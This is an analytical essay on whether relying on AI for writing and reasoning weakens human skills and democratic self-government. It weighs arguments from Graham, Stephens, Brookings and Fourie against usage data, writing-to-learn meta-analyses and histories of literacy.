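# Does relying on AI to write and reason weaken people's capacity to govern themselves?

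## The argument and its main versions

Large language models are computer systems that can write, summarize and answer questions in ordinary language. They became a mass product in November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, which more than a billion people now use. People ask these systems for school essays, work reports, cover letters and advice on decisions. Some writers argue that people keep the skills of writing and reasoning only by practice, that AI takes that practice away, and that law, elections and public debate will work worse among people who have lost those skills. They fear for self-government, meaning the capacity of a people to set its own aims, make and judge its own rules, and correct the officials or machines that act for it.

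The argument is a chain of five links.

1. People delegate writing and reasoning to AI. They have a machine do a task, or part of a task, that they would otherwise have done.
2. Doing those tasks is how people build the underlying skills and keep them.
3. So people's unaided performance falls, meaning how well they do the task once the tool is gone.
4. These losses add up across a society and from one generation to the next.
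5. Self-government needs the skills in question.

Each link can fail while the others hold. Link 1 might hold for prose but not for reasoning, if people hand over the phrasing and keep doing the thinking. Link 2 fails if the skill comes from something else, such as reading or arguing aloud. Link 3 fails if people lose no skill by using AI, as might happen when someone gives an office memo to a chatbot and spends the spare hour on a harder piece of writing. Link 4 fails if schools go on teaching the skill, or if enough specialists keep it. Link 5 fails if a country can govern itself well with few good writers, or if citizens with AI judge their officials better than citizens did without it.

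A chain like this is weaker than it seems on a quick reading. Someone who is 80% sure of each link, given the ones before it, should be only about 33% sure of all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Evidence for one link also does not carry over to the next. For example, an experiment in which students write worse after a month of using a chatbot would support link 3 but not link 5.

### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

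Deskilling at link 3 can take two forms. Skill atrophy is losing a skill through lack of practice. Failure to form a skill means never acquiring it, because a machine did the tasks that would have taught it. In *A Perishable Ability?*, an essay on whether people could stop being able to write, Cunha (2025) compares writing with driving, which people will have less reason to learn or stay good at once self-driving cars are normal. Someone who stops driving at forty and can no longer park at fifty has suffered atrophy, while a teenager who never learns to drive because the car has always driven itself has failed to form the skill.

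The forty-year-old driver knows what is missing and can probably get much of the skill back with practice, but the teenager never learned it. Researchers can detect atrophy by measuring the same people before and after they adopt a tool. To detect a failure to form a skill, they have to compare people who learned with the tool to people who learned without it.

Both differ from cognitive offloading, which means using something outside the head, such as a note, a map or a chatbot, to reduce mental work. Nobody thinks that using a shopping list weakens self-government. Offloading becomes deskilling only when the work it removes was also how people practiced the skill.

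The distinction at link 4 is between a loss to one person and a loss to a society. An accountant who can no longer draft a clear letter has a personal problem that a colleague can solve. As an example of a loss to a society, Cunha cites the Mycenaean Greeks, who kept their palace records in Linear B, a script that only a small class of scribes could write. When the palaces collapsed around 1200 BCE, the script went out of use, and nobody in the Aegean wrote again until the alphabet arrived centuries later. Although very few people had lost the skill, the whole society had lost writing. By contrast, almost nobody today can forge a horseshoe, but this hardly matters because the few who can are enough. Assessing link 4 therefore requires knowing how many people need a skill as well as how many have lost it.

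### The case that the loss is real

In *Writes and Write-Nots* (2024), the programmer, essayist and investor Paul Graham predicted that in a couple of decades there won't be many people who can write. He argues that writing well is hard because it requires clear thinking, which is also hard. Yet many jobs require writing, and more prestigious jobs tend to require more of it. Until recently, people who struggled to write could pay a ghostwriter or plagiarize, but otherwise they had to learn. AI now lets anyone avoid learning, both at school and at work. As a result, Graham expects moderately good writers to disappear, leaving only good writers and people who cannot write at all.

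Graham then considers the objection that technology makes skills obsolete all the time, and that no one minds the scarcity of blacksmiths. Graham answers that writing is a kind of thinking people can't do any other way, and quotes the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, "If you're thinking without writing, you only think you're thinking." A society of writes and write-nots would therefore be one of "thinks and think-nots". Graham expects intelligence to follow the same pattern as physical strength, which most people got from their work in preindustrial times and now get only by choosing to exercise.

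Graham's argument depends on link 2, which he asserts without trying to prove. His own evidence also slightly weakens his account of what AI is destroying. He observes that eminent professors have plagiarized the dullest boilerplate, and infers that they were not even halfway decent writers. If so, the old pressure to write failed to teach some of the people who faced the most of it, and the skill was scarcer before chatbots than his argument requires. He also does not reach link 5, because he calls a world of think-nots dangerous without saying what would go wrong in it.

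In *I'm Begging You*, a New York Times column from August, Bret Stephens (2026) asks readers never to use AI for writing, even for a first draft, an opening sentence or organizing notes. Stephens objects that the habit is "mentally enfeebling", like taking an escalator when one ought to take the stairs every day. (The computer scientist Stuart Russell has used the word "enfeeblement" for a similar danger to humanity as a whole.) The objection doesn't rest on dishonesty, which an acknowledgment can mostly cure, or on the quality of AI's writing, which Stephens concedes will soon be better than people's, if it isn't already. Stephens argues that writing makes people put a thought into grammatical form and test its coherence, and then exposes it to others who can hold the writer to it, which is why people ask for promises in writing.

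Stephens connects this to politics with two further claims. The first is that routine writing exercises the same mental muscle as important writing, so even trivial emails count. The second is that, in the past, people who learned to read and write also became better at making their own choices and defending their own interests. Stephens asks what happens when this process reverses and citizens can no longer contradict an argument because they have never practiced. Stephens offers President Trump's social media posts, and their hold on millions of Americans, as a hint of the answer, but adds that the posts reflect where the country stood a decade ago, before AI. A decline that began before chatbots must have other causes, and those causes may still account for most of it.

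### The case for replacement

The opposing view is that people will stop writing unaided, but that this is not a disaster. *AI has rendered traditional writing skills obsolete. Education needs to adapt* (2025) is a commentary by a teacher of undergraduate writing at UCLA, published by the Washington think tank Brookings. The author argues that people who write for a living, such as novelists, reporters, attorneys and academics, will still need the skill, and that AI will amplify it. Most students, however, will not write for a living. They will write progress reports, user manuals, cover letters and instructions for feeding the cat, all of which the author says AI can produce with modest supervision.

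The commentary calls the argument from mental discipline "valid" but predicts that it will not prevail because the efficiency gains from AI are too large. It cites the move from handwriting to typing as a precedent. A penmanship book from 1866 said that writing with a pen exercised perception, memory, judgment and taste. The commentary grants that people lost those benefits when they switched to typing, but holds that they gained far more.

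AI also makes writing fairer. Writing well used to be the privilege of people with the time and money for higher education, but now anyone can produce a well-made document in almost any language. Schools should instead teach students how to evaluate text for organization, clarity and logic. The author thinks people can do this without writing well themselves, just as someone who cannot play the piano can tell a good pianist from a bad one.

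The handwriting precedent is weak because typists stopped forming letters but kept composing sentences, and composing is the step Graham and Stephens care about. The keyboard's success is therefore little evidence of what happens when a machine composes. The prediction about efficiency is also weak, since it concerns only what people will do and would be just as true if the loss were serious. The point about evaluation is much stronger. If people can learn to judge an argument without having learned to make one, judgment alone may be enough to sustain link 5, and the loss of writing matters less. Whether they can is an empirical question, and a missing premise is probably harder to spot than a wrong note.

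The Brookings piece lists letters to city councils among humdrum documents. It treats them as one more chore to lift from people who never liked writing, and says residents who could not have written to the council before will be able to with AI. For Stephens, writing such a letter would be the practice by which a resident becomes able to argue with the council, and both views could be right about the same letter.

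### The case that it depends on the task

A third group holds that the answer depends on how and when people use AI to write. *Is AI making us dumber?* (Rosen, 2026), a report for Science News, describes research suggesting that AI can weaken learning when it replaces effort, and that tools which guide people without supplying the answer may help them keep their skills. Writing includes tasks as different as finding something to say and fixing commas, and there is no reason to expect the same harm from delegating each. A researcher who works out an argument in Korean and has a chatbot put it into English has delegated something quite different from a student who asks the chatbot what to argue. The writer's stage of life may matter just as much, since an attorney with twenty years of practice risks losing skills that a first-year law student risks never forming.

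People who write with AI often defend themselves in these terms. *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* reports that a detection program scored an op-ed by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-written. Druckenmiller compared writing with AI to using a calculator for math. The editor Paul Gigot said that what matters is whether a contributor's piece reflects the author's original argument. Stephens rejects the distinction and says that editing a machine's draft does not make it one's own.

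The disagreement is over a narrow question, whether a person can keep an argument in good order while a machine handles the prose. The task-by-task view depends on this being possible, and Lamport's line implies that it isn't.

### How much writing people already hand over

Link 1 is the easiest to check, and the figures support it with some qualifications. In Gallup's tracker of US employees, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 16% used AI at work daily in August 2026, 32% at least a few times a week, and 53% at least a few times a year. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) reported that writing and editing was the most common use in the second quarter, among 51% of those who used AI at work. Since 52% of employees were users at the time, roughly a quarter of US employees were writing or editing with AI at least occasionally.

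*AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) drew on a survey of 38,375 US adults and found that 55% of workers do not use AI regularly, while the 9% who say it saves them eight or more hours a week account for most of the total time saved. Better educated, better paid and more senior workers report much larger savings. The people who delegate most to AI probably also draft the most contracts, policies and reports, which makes average use a poor guide to what institutions stand to lose.

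In Gallup's newest release, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing since they took up AI, but most report no change in mental effort, which complicates the argument. If they are right, either the writing they gave up took little thought or they now put that thought into other work. People are not very good judges of their own mental effort, though, so this finding alone is weak evidence.

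Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, used software to classify about a million messages from individual accounts in OpenAI's records, so their findings don't depend on what users remember typing. Writing made up 40% of work-related messages in June 2025. About two-thirds of all writing requests asked ChatGPT to edit, critique, translate or otherwise change text the user had supplied, and the rest asked for new text. This is the best single piece of evidence for the task-by-task view, because most users started with their own text.

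Writing has since fallen from 34% of ChatGPT requests in July 2024 to 21%, according to OpenAI figures reported by Rijo (2026) in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*. The number of writing requests has almost certainly risen, though. Chatterji and colleagues counted 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and 2,627 million a year later. A 34% share of the earlier total is about 150 million writing requests a day, and even 21% of the later one is about 550 million. OpenAI's figures also leave out company accounts, according to its *Signals individual data* (2026), so some office writing may have moved to accounts they don't cover.

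Meanwhile, requests for advice have grown, which bears on the reasoning half of link 1. Rijo (2026), in *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions*, reports that making decisions is now the largest category of US work requests to ChatGPT, at 21.6%, and that advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year.

Published text offers a check that relies on neither surveys nor company data. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, examined 1.2 million open-access papers for 379 words that chatbots favor, such as "delves" and "potential". For each word they extended its 2018–2022 trend to estimate *p*, the share of papers that would contain it if humans wrote everything, and compared that with *q*, the share that actually did. Even if every AI-assisted paper contained the word, the assisted share β could be no smaller than

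β ≥ (*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*).

The word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025 against an expected 33%, which implies that AI was used in at least 0.17/0.67, or 25%, of abstracts. Larger sets of words give tighter bounds, and for full papers the estimate reached 89%. These estimates depend on human vocabulary having stayed on trend, which becomes less safe to assume each year as people pick up chatbots' habits.

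An estimate of this kind counts a paper as assisted whether AI wrote a section or polished a few paragraphs. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) puts the 2025 figure for astronomy at 54%, and nearly all the authors who declared such help said it was for grammar, clarity or language editing. AI-generated text seems to be much rarer. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) used a detection program on computer science papers from 2023 to 2025 and classed 20% of review articles and 11% of other papers as generated. Doctoral students may use AI more heavily. Stephens cites a check of 100 dissertations, a small sample, in which 19% were more than half AI-written.

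Holzwarth and colleagues also found a pattern that fits the Brookings case. Across 2025, the assisted share was 37% in countries where most people speak English natively and 72% elsewhere, and the vocabulary of the two groups, once very different, had nearly converged. Much of this delegation looks like help with a foreign language. But in passages of equal length from December 2025, researchers had used AI in 32% of those from Methods sections, which record what was done, and 68% of those from Discussion sections, which argue for what the results mean.

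## What writing does for the writer's thinking

Link 2 is the claim that people build and keep the skill of reasoning by writing. Whether researchers lose anything by using AI in the passages where they argue depends on this claim. The phrase "writing is thinking" conflates two versions of it. The first is that writing about a question improves the writer's thoughts on that question. The second is that years of writing make someone a better reasoner in general, including about matters they have never written about. The argument about self-government depends on the second version, but most of the evidence concerns the first.

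### How people compose

Thomson (2026), in *the process of writing*, traces the idea of writing as thinking partly to a theory that Linda Flower and John Hayes published in 1981. They divided composition into planning, translating (turning ideas into sentences) and reviewing, and argued that these are not separate stages because any of them can start in the middle of another. Someone who has typed "The council should reject the plan because" may find they have no reason to give, and go back to planning. A writer who plans and then has a machine produce the sentences may therefore miss gaps in their argument that they would have noticed only while forming the sentences themselves.

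Flower and Hayes based their model mainly on recordings of people thinking aloud as they wrote. Researchers can learn little from this method about how sentences form, because writers are mostly unaware of that step. In *Modeling and Remodeling Writing*, Hayes later added working memory to the model and removed planning and reviewing as separate processes. Galbraith and Baaijen (2018), in *The Work of Writing*, move further from the idea of stages, arguing that writers form their content as they write rather than retrieving it ready-made from memory.

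Not all writing changes what the writer thinks. In a 1987 book, Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia distinguished knowledge telling, in which writers put down what they already think, from knowledge transforming, in which producing the text changes what they think. As *Training writing skills* (Kellogg, 2008) describes the change, a writer rereads a paragraph, sees that it doesn't say what they meant, and sometimes rethinks what they meant. Young children rarely do this, because they attend to their own thoughts rather than to the text. Kellogg thinks advanced high school and college students typically can, and adds a more speculative third stage in which professionals also keep track of how a reader will interpret the text. The whole development takes more than two decades.

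People who can transform knowledge as they write don't always do so. Kellogg cites a 1980 study in which professional writers reworked the structure of their drafts while first-year college students mostly replaced individual words. This counts against Stephens's claim that even trivial emails exercise the mind. An email saying that a meeting has moved to three o'clock is knowledge telling, and writing it changes nobody's views. Writing such emails might still be useful practice for harder writing, but that needs its own evidence.

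Kellogg attributes the slow development to the limits of working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold and manipulate at once. Planning, forming sentences and reviewing all compete for it, so a student struggling with grammar has little attention left for the argument. In Kellogg's account, writers free up attention through practice, until they can form sentences almost automatically and recall facts about the subject quickly. Delegating the grammar to AI also frees up attention, which could count in its favor, but a student who gets the sentences from a chatbot doesn't develop the automatic skill and will need the chatbot again for the next essay.

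People can also write well without thinking well. In *Students' Disciplinary Writing Processes*, 15 eleventh-grade students thought aloud while writing from sources, and subject teachers judged both their thinking and their texts. For history, Holdinga and colleagues (2021) found that planning affected the quality of the text but not of the thinking, and concluded that the two "appear to be separate processes". The sample is too small to settle the question, but the result suggests that a well-planned essay is not proof of a well-considered view.

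### What classroom experiments have found

In a writing-to-learn experiment, one group of students writes about a subject, a similar group does something else or writes less, and both take a test on it. *The effects of school-based writing-to-learn interventions on academic achievement* (Bangert-Drowns, Hurley and Wilkinson, 2004) combined 48 school programs and found a "small, positive impact". A reanalysis of their data, *dat.bangertdrowns2004*, puts the average effect at 0.22 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.31).

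*The Effects of Writing on Learning in Science, Social Studies, and Mathematics* (Steve Graham, Kiuhara and MacKay, 2020) combined 56 later experiments. According to Clearing House Unterricht's *Learning through writing* (2023), a review for teachers, they involved 6,235 students, and the average effect of writing on learning was 0.30, with an interval of 0.20 to 0.41.

Both figures are standardized differences:

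effect = (*M*₁ − *M*₀) / *s*

where *M*₁ is the average score of the students who wrote, *M*₀ is the average of the comparison group, and *s* is the standard deviation of the scores. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, an effect of 0.30 is worth 4.5 points. If scores follow a bell curve, about 62% of the writers beat the comparison group's average, against 50% if writing did nothing. A randomly chosen writer beats a randomly chosen student from the other group about 58% of the time. For something as cheap as a writing assignment this is a worthwhile gain, but it is much less than "writing is thinking" would lead one to expect.

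In the reanalysis of the 48 programs, the true effect also varies widely between them, with a standard deviation of 0.22, as large as the average effect. This implies that writing did no good or did slight harm in roughly one program in six.

Some of the variation may come from what teachers asked students to write. Clearing House Unterricht's *Individual findings of the meta-analysis at a glance* (2023) lists an average effect of 0.40 for assignments with metacognitive prompts, which ask students to reflect on their own understanding, and 0.15 for those without, with an interval that included zero. The effect was 0.42 for argumentative writing and 0.18 for recording information, as the distinction between transforming and telling would predict. Steve Graham and colleagues found none of these differences statistically significant, so the differences are only suggestive. The difference for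 prompts deserves more weight because Bangert-Drowns and colleagues also found it. If it is real, much of the benefit comes from answering good questions about one's own understanding, which a teacher could ask aloud.

Study design may matter as well. The average was 0.21 in experiments that assigned students at random and 0.42 in those that didn't. This difference was not significant either, but 0.2 is the safer figure to rely on.

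One of the more impressive results for writing comes from a weak comparison. Seventy-three tenth-grade biology students in four classes wrote a textbook article on biotechnology for younger children. Two of the classes then wrote a newspaper article developing the same ideas, while the others did ordinary classwork such as copying from the board or filling in worksheets. The students who wrote twice scored 0.70 standard deviations higher on the next test and 1.09 higher eight weeks later. A class debate would have been a harder test of writing's benefits than copying from the board.

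All these experiments measured knowledge of a school subject, usually one the students had just written about. They found a modest effect, which supports the narrower idea. They did not test whether years of writing make people better at judging an unfamiliar argument.

### This year's text and next year's judgment

The broader idea requires an explanation of how writing today could affect reasoning later. In *Writing Is Not Thinking*, Fourie (2026), an economist at Stellenbosch University, offers one for scholars. He accepts that writing can be part of thinking but denies that people must therefore do every part of it themselves. He identifies at least seven tasks in what scholars call writing.

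| Task | What it involves | Fourie's starting view |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | Putting settled content into grammatical sentences | Authors can often delegate it |
| Externalization | Making a vague idea explicit enough to inspect | Forms the author's thinking in learning and discovery |
| Generating candidates | Producing alternative claims, structures, examples and phrasings | Useful only if the author has criteria for comparing them |
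| Revision and criticism | Finding faults and changing the account | People and AI may work well together here |
| Selection and verification | Deciding what is supported, important and attributable | The author stays accountable |
| Narrative design | Choosing causes, emphasis, order and examples | Part of judgment, because it changes what readers believe |
| Deliberate practice | Building the ability to do all of this later | Today's manuscript cannot show its value |

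The last row, practice, differs from the others because writers get it by doing the other six jobs. Steve Graham takes a stricter view of delegation, cautioning in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What do students lose when they stop writing?* that people can't hand any part of the writing process to AI without losing something. His own meta-analysis can't settle the disagreement, because the experiments tested whole assignments and not the tasks within them.

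In Fourie's account, a writer produces both the text published now and the judgment the writer will have next year. Judgment here means roughly unaided performance, measured on new problems after a delay. He also distinguishes two kinds of delegation, where *d*ₗ is the machine's share of the language work and *d*ᵣ is its share of first putting the problem into words. Both run from 0 to 1, and *d* stands for the pair. Someone who asks a chatbot for a complete essay scores high on both, while someone who writes a rough account and then asks for better English has a high *d*ₗ and a low *d*ᵣ.

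Next year's judgment is then

*J*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)*J*ₜ + *L*(*g*(*d*ᵣ), *r*(*d*), *v*(*d*), *f*(*d*); *J*ₜ)

with these symbols:

- *J*ₜ is the author's judgment in the current period *t*, and *J*ₜ₊₁ is judgment in the next.
- δ is the fraction of judgment that fades each period.
- *L* is the judgment gained through practice. It also depends on *J*ₜ, because the same practice may teach a beginner and an expert different amounts.
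- *g* is generation, the author's own work of turning a vague idea into explicit words.
- *r* is revision, *v* is verification against sources and data, and *f* is feedback from other people.

Delegation weakens a writer's later judgment when it reduces these four activities without replacing them. Generation falls as *d*ᵣ rises, because the AI does the framing. The other three can rise or fall. A chatbot that supplies a finished answer may displace all four, but one that criticizes the writer's own attempt may lead to more revision and feedback than the writer would otherwise get.

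Fourie puts no numbers in the equation, but invented ones can show how it behaves. Suppose an author's judgment starts at 100, loses a tenth of its value each year, and gains 10 from practice, so it stays level. If delegating the framing cuts the yearly gain from 10 to 6, judgment falls to 96 after one year and about 74 after ten, and keeps falling toward 60. The first year's drop is small enough that the author could overlook it and a short experiment could easily miss it.

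Whether delegating writing to AI is worthwhile depends on how much weight is given to the writer's later judgment. Fourie writes the total value as *W*ₜ = *Q*ₜ + ω*J*ₜ₊₁, where *Q*ₜ is the quality of the current text, *J*ₜ₊₁ is later judgment, and ω is the weight on that judgment. If delegation improves the text by 5 and reduces later judgment by 4, it raises total value only when ω is below 1.25. A journal editor assessing one submission may reasonably put ω near zero, but a university teaching first-year students should give later judgment more weight.

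The best support for including *g* in the equation comes from memory research. Fourie cites a meta-analysis of 86 studies in which people who produced material themselves did about 0.40 standard deviations better than people who read it. Most of those studies tested memory for simple verbal material, and the advantage shrank as the material became more complex. Better memory also doesn't necessarily mean better judgment. Fourie acknowledges that the four activities are a modeling choice, not an estimate, so the equation makes the claim more precise but no more likely to be true.

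### The historian who asks for a draft first

Fourie's main example is an economic historian working in an archive. She knows a familiar explanation from the literature, but it can't account for one document that an unfamiliar explanation would. Before stating the problem in her own words, she asks a chatbot for a draft. The draft will usually be a clear version of the familiar explanation. She can still change every sentence, but she is now comparing revisions with a finished text instead of building an account from the archive.

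Fourie suggests that she will favor versions that resemble the draft:

*q̃*ᵢ = *q*ᵢ + α(*J*ₜ, *u*ₜ) · *s*(*x*ᵢ, *x*₀) + εᵢ

Here *x*ᵢ is any version she considers and *x*₀ is the machine's first draft. The version's true quality is *q*ᵢ, the quality she perceives is *q̃*ᵢ, and εᵢ is random error. The similarity between the version and the draft is *s*, and α is the weight she unknowingly gives that similarity. Fourie expects α to rise with her uncertainty, *u*ₜ, and fall as her judgment, *J*ₜ, improves.

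Suppose the rival explanation deserves a 7 and the familiar one a 6, the familiar one matches the draft completely (*s* = 1) and the rival not at all (*s* = 0), and there is no random error. If α is 0.5, she rates the familiar explanation 6.5 and picks the rival. If α is 2, she rates the familiar explanation 8 and picks it over the better one, and writing more versions doesn't help because she ranks all of them with the same bias.

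AI also gives an author who makes no effort a plausible manuscript, where she used to have a blank page. Let *e* be the effort of another attempt and Δ*q* the improvement she expects from it later, measured in the same units. A patient author tries again whenever Δ*q* > *e*. Most people give immediate effort extra weight, so they try again only when βΔ*q* > *e*, with β below 1. If β is 0.7 and another attempt takes 10 units of effort, she tries again only if she expects an improvement of more than about 14.3 units. Otherwise, she may settle for a draft that she knows isn't quite her own argument.

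The evidence for all this comes from other settings. In one experiment Fourie cites, engineers who saw an example design reproduced its flaws, including flaws the researchers had explicitly warned them about. The closest study to the historian's case gave 2,582 people a writing assistant whose suggestions favored one side of a public question. They ended up about 0.4 points nearer that side on a five-point scale than people who wrote unaided. Seeing the same arguments as fixed text moved people less, and warnings made no measurable difference. The shift is small, though, and the study's researchers attribute it to writing in support of a position, not to comparison with a first draft.

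The historian's case is also a reason to doubt Druckenmiller's comparison of AI to a calculator. Kirton (2026), in *What do we lose through using Generative AI to write?*, points out that someone who is good at math reaches the same answer by hand as with a calculator. A historian and a chatbot have no single correct answer to reach, so a historian who accepts the chatbot's draft replaces her own interpretation with a more predictable one. Kirton allows that deferring to the machine makes sense when a task rewards only what is expected. Many office documents are such tasks.

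### When English is the obstacle

Fourie's contrasting case is a researcher with good data who reads English fluently but writes it slowly. She needs three hours to write a publishable page that a native speaker could write in one, and reviewers still complain about the language. Nobody can judge the quality of her evidence from her difficulty with English. Fourie cites a survey of researchers in eight countries. Among those with one English-language publication, people from countries with lower English proficiency were roughly 2.5 times as likely as native speakers to say they had had a paper rejected because of their English.

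Fourie treats writing an argument as a search through possible versions. The number an author can examine is

*n* = *B* / (*c*ᵥ + *c*ₛ)

where *B* is the time available, *c*ᵥ is the time needed to produce a version and *c*ₛ is the time needed to check it against the evidence. Take two researchers with 40 hours each who need an hour to check a version, and keep Fourie's ratio of three to one. If the native speaker drafts a version in 3 hours and the other in 9, they can examine 10 versions and 4. If AI cuts drafting to an hour for both, each can examine 20. Both gain, but the second-language writer gains more and the gap closes. Checking still limits them, since even free drafting would allow only 40 versions.

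The calculation assumes that she can judge English drafts as well as a native speaker can. If she can't, she loses part of the gain. Evidence from published work fits the prediction loosely. In a study of more than two million preprints, researchers who apparently began writing with AI went on to post more papers. The estimated increase was largest among scholars with Asian names at Asian institutions, at about 89% on two of the three sites. Fourie warns that AI detectors often misclassify the unaided prose of second-language writers. Fourie also warns that the study inflated the apparent increase by dating each author's adoption from a month in which they had posted a paper. The study counted papers and didn't measure whether anyone's arguments improved.

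Experiments on hiring and investment give cleaner support. When applicants could use ChatGPT, evaluators became 4 to 9% less accurate at telling strong applicants from weak ones. But they became more accurate for applicants from non-English-speaking countries, because poor English had been hiding real ability.

The second researcher runs the same risk as the historian if she asks the chatbot what her data mean. If she instead writes her account in rough English, or in her own language, and then asks for help with the prose, she removes a difficulty that has nothing to do with her evidence.

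### McCloskey's objection

All this assumes that an author can delegate the language and keep the framing, which the economist Deirdre McCloskey disputed in *Economical Writing* (1985). She argued that writing is part of producing results, because scholars learn the details of an argument only by writing it out, and often find a flaw in its foundations as they do. An idea that seemed true in the mind "looks a lot like an error when moored to the page." They also make discoveries this way, for instance when searching for a precise word to describe an obstacle to trade sharpens their notion of the obstacle. If she is right, an author who delegates the sentences also delegates some of the framing, so *d*ₗ and *d*ᵣ can't vary independently.

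Fourie concedes that writing forms content, which is why he includes judgment as a second output in his model. He also admits that his search calculation doesn't answer the rest of the objection. The calculation holds only if drafting becomes easier while the quality of the versions and the author's ability to check them stay the same, which McCloskey doubts. He therefore limits it to tasks in which composing and judging are largely separate, such as describing a settled method. It is least reliable for an original argument from unsettled evidence.

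Biomedical researchers seem to do the reverse, using AI more in their Discussion sections than in their Methods. Much of this use may be polishing, which would be less worrying.

McCloskey argues from experience rather than experiments, but most people who have written anything difficult will recognize her account of finding errors while writing. It shows that somebody has to work the argument out in detail, but not that they have to do it in polished English. A researcher who has written out the whole argument in Korean has had the chance to find the flaw, and loses much less by delegating the translation. Fourie and McCloskey recommend nearly the same routine, in which authors write their own account, get criticism and revise.

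### Whether speech or editing could do the same work

Lamport's remark about thinking without writing implies that nothing can substitute for writing. Peters (2025), in *Cognitive Processes in Writing-to-Learn*, specifies that writing, rather than thinking or speaking, produces the learning in writing-to-learn. But this is part of how researchers define the idea, not a finding of the meta-analyses. Most of their experiments compared students who wrote with students who didn't, so they provide little evidence about how writing compares with debate.

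Speech may help thinking in many of the ways writing does. Before the 1870s, according to the Inquirer article, American students took oral exams, and colleges mainly trained future ministers and lawyers, who needed to speak well. It would be strange to conclude that those students weren't really thinking. Speaking also forces people to put a vague idea into words, and an opponent may raise objections that a writer working alone would never imagine. Mathematics can help too. In *Clear Writing Produces Clearer Thoughts*, the economist Romer discusses another economist who used two phrases, apparently without noticing that they might refer to different things. Romer thinks clear writing might have raised the question, but that clear mathematical theory certainly would have.

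Speech leaves no lasting record. Kellogg describes a text as an external form of memory, and nobody can hold a twenty-step argument in working memory while checking step three against step seventeen. Conversation is therefore probably a good substitute for writing only when the argument is short. Dictation software narrows the gap, because a person can frame an argument aloud, leave the typing to the software, and then read and revise the transcript.

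Editing a machine's draft is a more doubtful substitute, especially for beginners. The first-year students who only swapped words were revising their own work, and a fluent draft by someone else would have given them even fewer reasons to change its structure. An expert can check such a draft against years of knowledge of the subject that a beginner doesn't yet have. This is a problem for the Brookings proposal to teach evaluation instead of composition. But Kellogg reports that college students revised better after eight minutes of instruction to think about the whole text, so schools may be able to teach deeper editing fairly quickly.

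A chatbot could also make students write more. Many submit an essay once, get a grade and never revise it. Fourie suggests that a system that asks students for a claim, points out a contradiction and requires them to fix it might give them more practice than writing alone.

### What Fourie's predictions still need

Fourie acknowledges that researchers have tested little of his account. Nobody has measured whether easier drafting leads scholars to better arguments or only to more papers. An experiment in high school mathematics directly supports the prediction that assisted work improves while unaided ability declines, but no study of scholarly writing does. Nobody has directly tested either half of the historian's story, the pull of the first draft or the temptation to stop too early, on scholars. Nor has anyone directly tested Fourie's prediction that whole fields will come to study a narrower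 range of questions.

His own paper illustrates the difficulty. He discloses that he used Claude and OpenAI's Codex for drafting, revision and mathematical derivation, and readers cannot tell from the paper how this affected his judgment.

He proposes a test that would give some writers a machine's draft at the start and others help only after their own attempt, then compare how both groups later perform without the tool. If the groups do equally well, and the first doesn't stick more closely to the initial framing, he says the drawbacks he describes are small. He would also drop his advice to write one's own account first if it gave no protection. There is already some reason to doubt that it does. In an experiment on how explanations of data change people's beliefs, participants who first reasoned privately were only slightly harder to persuade, and the difference was not statistically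 significant.

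## What writing and literacy did for law, states and democracy

Classroom experiments last weeks or months, so they can't show what happens when a whole society gains or loses a skill. History gives a longer view, because every society once lived without writing. If widespread literacy gave societies written law, critical history and democracy, its decline would threaten all three, and link 5 looks strong. A decline in writing may matter much less if those things came mostly from schools, cities or trade.

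### Plato's story about the invention of writing

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, a dialogue from about 360 BCE, Socrates tells a story about Theuth, the Egyptian god who invented writing. Theuth promises King Thamus that writing will make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memories. Thamus replies that inventors are too fond of their inventions to judge them, and calls writing "a recipe not for memory, but for reminder." He predicts that people who rely on it will stop exercising their memories and become forgetful. He also predicts that they will read many things without a teacher, and so will seem wise while knowing very little.

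Socrates then adds his own complaint, that a text can't answer questions. A reader who asks what it means gets the same words again, and the author isn't there to defend them.

Thamus was right that people would stop memorizing. Greek reciters knew thousands of lines of Homer by heart, and hardly anyone memorizes that much now. But societies didn't come to know less, because libraries hold far more than anyone can remember. His prediction about false wisdom is harder to judge. Reading without a teacher has left some people too confident about things they only half understand, but it has given others most of their education.

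Ong, in *Orality and Literacy*, noticed decades ago that people were making much the same objections to computers as Thamus made to writing. People on both sides of the debate about AI now cite the passage. Optimists say that a great philosopher worried about writing, yet civilization did fine, but they are generalizing from one case. Pessimists say that Thamus correctly predicted which skill would fade, but they are counting only what people lost. At most, the story supports link 3, that a skill fades when people stop practicing it.

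Writing is also an imperfect precedent for AI, because it took over storing thoughts, whereas a chatbot can take over producing them. Socrates's complaint hardly applies to a chatbot, which can answer questions about what it has written. Thamus's second prediction applies better to chatbots than it did to books, since a student can now hand in a fluent essay on a subject without having read anything about it.

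### The case that literacy made critical thought possible

*The Consequences of Literacy* (Goody and Watt, 1963) makes the best-known argument that writing transformed societies. Goody and Watt argue that societies with and without writing differ in how they hand down knowledge, and they reject the old idea that people without writing have a different kind of mind. Without writing, people pass on what they know in conversation, and each generation remembers what still matters to it and forgets the rest.

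Their main example is the Tiv of Nigeria, who recited genealogies about twelve generations deep and used them in court to settle people's rights and duties. Early British administrators wrote these genealogies down for later officials to consult. Forty years later, the Tiv said the written versions were wrong, while the officials treated them as fact. Neither side realized that the Tiv had been adjusting the genealogies all along to fit current relationships between families.

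Something similar happened in Gonja, a state in what is now northern Ghana. Around 1900, people said that its founder had seven sons, one for each division whose chiefs could become king. Two of the divisions then disappeared, and around 1960 people said that the founder had five sons. So the memory that Thamus wanted to protect was less faithful than he supposed.

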